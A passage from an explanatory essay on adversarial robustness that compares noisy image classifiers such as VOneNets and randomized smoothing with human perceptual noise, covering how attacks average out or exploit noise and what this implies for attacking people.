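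The comparison requires strong attacks, because the two versions will look equally robust if an attack is too weak to break either. This is a concern for DiffPure, whose accuracy later fell to 42% when Du and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients.

Freezing the noise can also show that a network is easier to attack than it looks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defense that adds noise to a picture at several resolutions and combines answers from several layers of a network. They plotted the loss for small changes to a picture and saw many spikes. The surface was much smoother with the noise frozen, so most of the spikes came from the noise. Their attack eventually reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

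Even there, noise was a smaller obstacle than the defense's unusual rule for combining the layers' answers. Optimizing against a version that used a plain average cut accuracy from 54% to 33%. Averaging gradients over the noise cut another 5 points. Most of the remaining drop came from combining more steps, more samples per step and a different loss.

Nobody can run this test on a person, since a double pass freezes only the specks on the screen and not the internal noise.

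Experimenters could add noise instead of removing it. If the person's only internal noise arises early, and the added external noise has the same effect as that internal noise, d′ should fall by a factor of √2 when noise merely hides the effect of an altered picture. A larger fall would suggest that noise also erases part of the effect. The result would be hard to interpret if the added noise also suppressed the visual system's response, and the test would need a great many trials at a d′ of 0.07.

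### Networks with brain-like noise

Neuroscientists have tried building the brain's noise into image classifiers. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of ordinary classifiers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. The model filters the picture for stripes of various widths and orientations, then adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, as in recordings from monkeys. The researchers called the combined networks VOneNets.

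The attacks averaged ten gradients per step. Under these attacks, one standard network kept 16% accuracy on ImageNet, and its VOneNet version kept 51%. On unaltered pictures, the VOneNet version was less accurate, at 72% compared with 76%. Leaving out the noise lowered its accuracy under attack by 31 points.

They also trained a network with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of the improvement in robustness. Since there was no noise to confuse the attacker, this part of the robustness must come from what the later layers learned while the noise was on. This is evidence that noise can change the response itself, at least during training.

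*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a network that recognizes spoken words. Training with noise made the network more robust even in tests without noise, and leaving the noise on during tests helped further. A moderate amount of noise worked best, since too much made different words hard to tell apart.

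They also found that, in the layer where the noise enters, the network's noisy responses to the clean and the altered input overlapped so much for small attacks that a simple classifier could hardly separate them. This overlap is compatible with both hiding and shrinking, because it makes the attack's effect hard to detect and also stops later layers from responding reliably to the difference, which limits how far the response probability can move.

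All these attacks were weak by the usual standards. The original VOneNet tests that limited the change to each color value allowed a change of at most one level out of 255. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2022) tested the same front end on CIFAR-10 with the more common limit of 8 levels, again averaging ten gradients per step. A small network with the front end kept 9.5% accuracy, about chance level, while a similar network trained on adversarial examples kept 31.5%.

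Without noise, the VOneNet version kept only 0.9%, so the noise made some difference. Su and Kempe's combination of ordinary Gaussian noise and wavelets, a standard set of mathematical filters, did better, keeping between 21% and 25%. These figures may still be too high, because the attack took only 20 steps, and attacks on other strongly randomized defenses have needed over 1,000.

Training also mattered in networks not modeled on the brain. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that unless a network had been trained with noise, the noise gave almost no protection against attackers who adapted to it.

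It is less clear why brain-like noise works better with some features than with others. Adding the same noise to an ordinary network gave less than half of VOneNet's improvement. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology*, Dapello called the reason "a pretty open question". In the same article, Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind the smoothing guarantee, doubted that anyone understands the brain well enough to copy its robustness. Some later work, including *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), removes the noise generator from its VOneNet models.

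In the most recent experiment, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*) varied the shape of the noise. They measured how attacks changed activity in one layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They then added noise to that layer, strongest in the directions the attacks had changed most, and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures.

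Under a white-box attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the network with structured noise kept 54% accuracy, compared with 26% for equally strong noise without the structure. The later layers seem to have learned to ignore the directions that attacks exploit. But the advantage of structured noise was much smaller against the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, so part of the benefit may come from disrupting the gradients.

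If these networks are a guide, people may owe some of their robustness to having learned to see with noisy neurons. Averaging their answers would not remove that robustness. But there is no direct evidence for this in people, and the robustness that VOneNets gained was largely gone at 8 levels.

### How noise helps an attacker

Noise can also make an observer easier to attack. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can show the same input repeatedly until the observer errs by chance. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something after their parents have said no. If answers are independent and each is right with probability p, then N answers are all right with probability p^N. When p is 95%, the probability of at least one wrong answer in 20 tries is 64%.

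A classifier with frozen noise gives the same answer to a given input every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the input. The frozen noise pattern may make the classifier get that input wrong every time, but the chance of this is only 5%.

Voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In simulations by Lucas and colleagues, randomized smoothing did worse against repeated tries than its frozen version did, even with votes over 100 noisy copies of each picture. Pictures are vulnerable when the copies are nearly split. If 55% of copies get the right label, a vote over about 100 copies is right roughly 84% of the time, and an attacker with 20 tries has a 97% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

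Noise can also help an attacker who wants to change the usual answer, because it gives the response probability a slope that the attacker can measure. Suppose someone asks an observer, "Does this look like a cat?" about a picture whose cat-likeness is one unit below the observer's criterion. The next table uses the signal detection model to show how many answers, relative to the best case, are needed to measure the effect of the same tiny change.

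| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a "yes" | Relative number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 3,200 |
| 0.33 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.63 | 6% | 1 |
| 2 | 31% | 4 |
| 10 | 46% | 96 |

Some noise is therefore better for this attacker than none, and the best amount makes the person say yes about 6% of the time. More noise than that makes the slope shallower and the answers more random.

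The benefit disappears if the attacker can work at the decision boundary. HopSkipJump, for example, searches for the boundary before it tries any random patterns. A comparison of two opposite changes also starts where the person could choose either one. A person without response noise would pick the more cat-like omelet every time, so in that task noise only increases the number of trials the attacker needs.

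### People compared with randomized classifiers

Attackers broke many randomized classifiers by averaging out the noise, but they had advantages that an optimizer working with a person lacks. The biggest was access to gradients, whereas a person's choice between two pictures gives at most one bit of information.

An attacker might use a network fitted to recordings of brain activity as a substitute for the person. But *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to a picture can drastically shift the predictions of such models, even accurate ones. An attacker who followed their gradients might therefore find weaknesses that the person does not share. Models trained on adversarial examples would be better substitutes, because they were more stable and the directions they were sensitive to were more brain-like.

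Repeating a query also costs much more with people than with a classifier on the attacker's own computer, where the cost is negligible. If each comparison takes three seconds and participants earn $15 an hour, internal noise at the level of the omelet experiment raises the cost of one rough gradient estimate for a 256 by 256 color picture from about $1,300 to $220,000. A large organization could afford one such estimate, but an attack takes many steps, each of which needs a new one.

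A randomized classifier draws new random numbers each time, while a person's repeated answers may be correlated because the noise changes slowly or the person remembers an earlier answer. This correlation makes both nagging and averaging less effective. Suppose again that a person is right 95% of the time, but that half of the noise variance comes from a component that stays the same over all 20 tries. The chance of at least one mistake falls from 64% to about 34%. Someone with a stable correct belief may never make a mistake, while a mistake caused only by a stable false belief will recur on every try.

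Attackers usually know the distribution of a classifier's random numbers, though not the numbers themselves. Carlini and colleagues consider it legitimate for a defense to keep fresh random numbers secret if their distribution is public. Nobody knows the exact distribution of a person's internal noise, but this is probably the least important difference between people and classifiers. Each answer is already a sample from that distribution, so an optimizer can average answers without knowing it. Knowing the distribution would mainly help the optimizer choose the size of its probes and the number of trials.

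An attack on a classifier can work even if the attacker has only a rough idea of the noise used to defend it. In one test by Dziedzic and Krishnan, a network defended with Gaussian noise had 52% accuracy on adversarial examples designed for Gaussian noise, but only 24% on examples designed for a different, stronger type of noise.

How much noise protects a person also depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker needs only one mistake, noise is a weakness, and the attacker may not need to alter anything. For example, someone might resubmit a forbidden advertisement until a tired moderator approves it. If 20 people independently judged an unaltered picture, each with the 75% accuracy of Elsayed and colleagues' participants, there would be a 99.7% chance that at least one of them got it wrong.

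If the attacker has to change the observer's usual answer, mistakes caused by noise don't count as successes. The altered picture must move the response probability past one half, or past another threshold the attacker has set. Noise then makes the search longer, but it makes the goal harder to reach only if it also weakens the picture's effect on the average response.
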